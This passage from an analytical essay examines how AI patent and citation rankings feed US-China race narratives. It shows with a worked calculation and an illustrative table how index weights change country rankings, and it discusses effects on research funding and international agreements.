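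Qiu and colleagues, whose correction for home bias moved China from second to fourth place in total citations, say that rankings considerably influence policymakers. They add that alarming accounts of Chinese science often use rankings as their main evidence and have contributed to new barriers to scientific collaboration. Their example of a harmful policy is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. They cite research suggesting that it hurt US and Chinese scientists about equally.

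However, Qiu's team did not measure how much rankings influenced any of these decisions. The China Initiative was officially a response to spying and trade secret theft, which a government could fear regardless of a country's citation ranking. Transformer's history of the race narrative, which begins in 2017, mentions no patent or citation figures. It emphasizes China's national AI plan, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, claims about Chinese spending, and companies' interest in contracts and light regulation.

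There is also evidence that officials can recognise a sales pitch. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a huge state programme to build AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. OpenAI wanted billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch. Huang's use of the patent share looks similar, since he estimated a much smaller gap between US and Chinese models in the same talk.

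A statistic can affect policy even if experts don't believe it, by persuading legislators or voters or by giving a government a public justification for something it already wanted to do. In their review of writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks report that critics think the narrative exaggerates China's capabilities and encourages a self-reinforcing military build-up. Rankings are probably a minor cause of racing compared with security fears and commercial interests. Researchers could measure their influence by showing policymakers either patent shares or benchmark results, chosen at random, and then asking how much safety testing they would give up to stay ahead.

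Patent figures can also mislead officials about a rival's aims. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, doesn't mention general or superhuman AI. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence. Many patents on power grids and factory equipment would fit a policy of spreading AI through industry. An American official who read those patents as a sign of a race for superintelligence could misjudge China's aims as well as its capability.

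### How weights decide a composite ranking

Composite indices combine many indicators into one score, which hides how much patents and citations affect it. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses 42 indicators, including patents, to rank 36 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024). Its designers chose the default weights after consulting an expert panel, and users can change them. With the default weights, the United States has ranked first every year since 2018, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024).

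In the 2025 edition, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to AIGazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*. These totals are enough to test whether more weight on patents could put China first. Assume that the score is a weighted average from 0 to 100, and that the user adds weight v to patents and reduces all the existing weights in proportion. In the most favourable case for China, it scores 100 on patents and the United States scores zero. The two countries are then level when:

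(1 − v) × 36.95 + v × 100 = (1 − v) × 78.60

This gives v = 29%. If the United States instead scores 16, because it had about 16% as many AI patents as China in 2024, the extra weight must be 33%. By comparison, each of 42 equally weighted indicators would have a weight of 2.4%. Any modest change in the weight on patents therefore would not erase the US lead in this index.

Countries with closer scores or very uneven strengths can move much further. The next table ranks six countries with a simple index that combines AI patents per head with AI researchers and developers per head, both as reported by Stanford HAI. On each indicator, the highest of the six countries scores 100 and the others score in proportion. The index is an illustration and does not reconstruct the Vibrancy Tool.

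| Country | Score with 75% weight on patents | Score with equal weights | Score with 25% weight on patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 78 | 55 | 33 |
| United States | 39 | 46 | 52 |
| Singapore | 32 | 54 | 77 |
| Switzerland | 26 | 51 | 75 |
| Germany | 20 | 31 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 14 | 25 | 35 |

South Korea falls from first place to last when the same data are weighted differently. Any choice of weights is a judgement about what matters, and it should depend on the decision the index is meant to inform. A government that wants to attract researchers has no reason to use the same weights as one that wants to regulate frontier models.

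### Research money and international agreements

Outside the two leading countries, a misleading indicator is more likely to waste money than to start a race. Suppose an international fund divides its AI research budget among Germany, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Switzerland in proportion to the AI patents each was granted in 2024. Germany would get 68% of the money and Switzerland 1%. If the fund instead used papers in Stanford's top 100 for the same year, Germany would get 27% and Switzerland 23%.

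Neither division is right. The patent count leaves out inventions that Swiss companies patent through the European Patent Office, and the paper count depends on just 30 credits. But a fund that used only patents would almost entirely miss a country with strong researchers and would give governments a reason to subsidise patents.

Patent counts can also fail to reflect the strength of a country's laboratories. The United Kingdom has far fewer AI patents than Germany but nearly as many large-scale models as the whole European Union. A British minister who looked only at patents might underestimate the country's influence over how companies develop frontier models.

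An international agreement needs to include the countries that could make it fail by staying out. A limit on very large training runs would need the countries where leading developers work, and probably those that make the chips or host large data centres. Taiwan would therefore be important for its chip factories. Luxembourg's absence would matter much less, despite its high rank in patents per head, unless it hosted a lot of computing power. South Korea leads that ranking and also builds notable models, so someone relying on the ranking would be right to include it.

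Negotiators also need a good estimate of the gap between the leader and its rivals. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. If the rewards of leading are high, the bargain can prevent a race only when the gap is within a certain range. Negotiators who misjudge the gap could reject a workable bargain or propose one that the other side has no reason to keep.

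A lagging country's behavior also depends on its capability. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging country does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if it is not very capable or if the rivalry is only moderate. An inflated patent count could make such a country look like an urgent threat, and the leader might then demand restrictions that the country would have followed anyway.

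Race language can make an agreement harder to reach even when estimates of capability are good. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made work very difficult for people arguing for safety rules in China. This is only one person's account.
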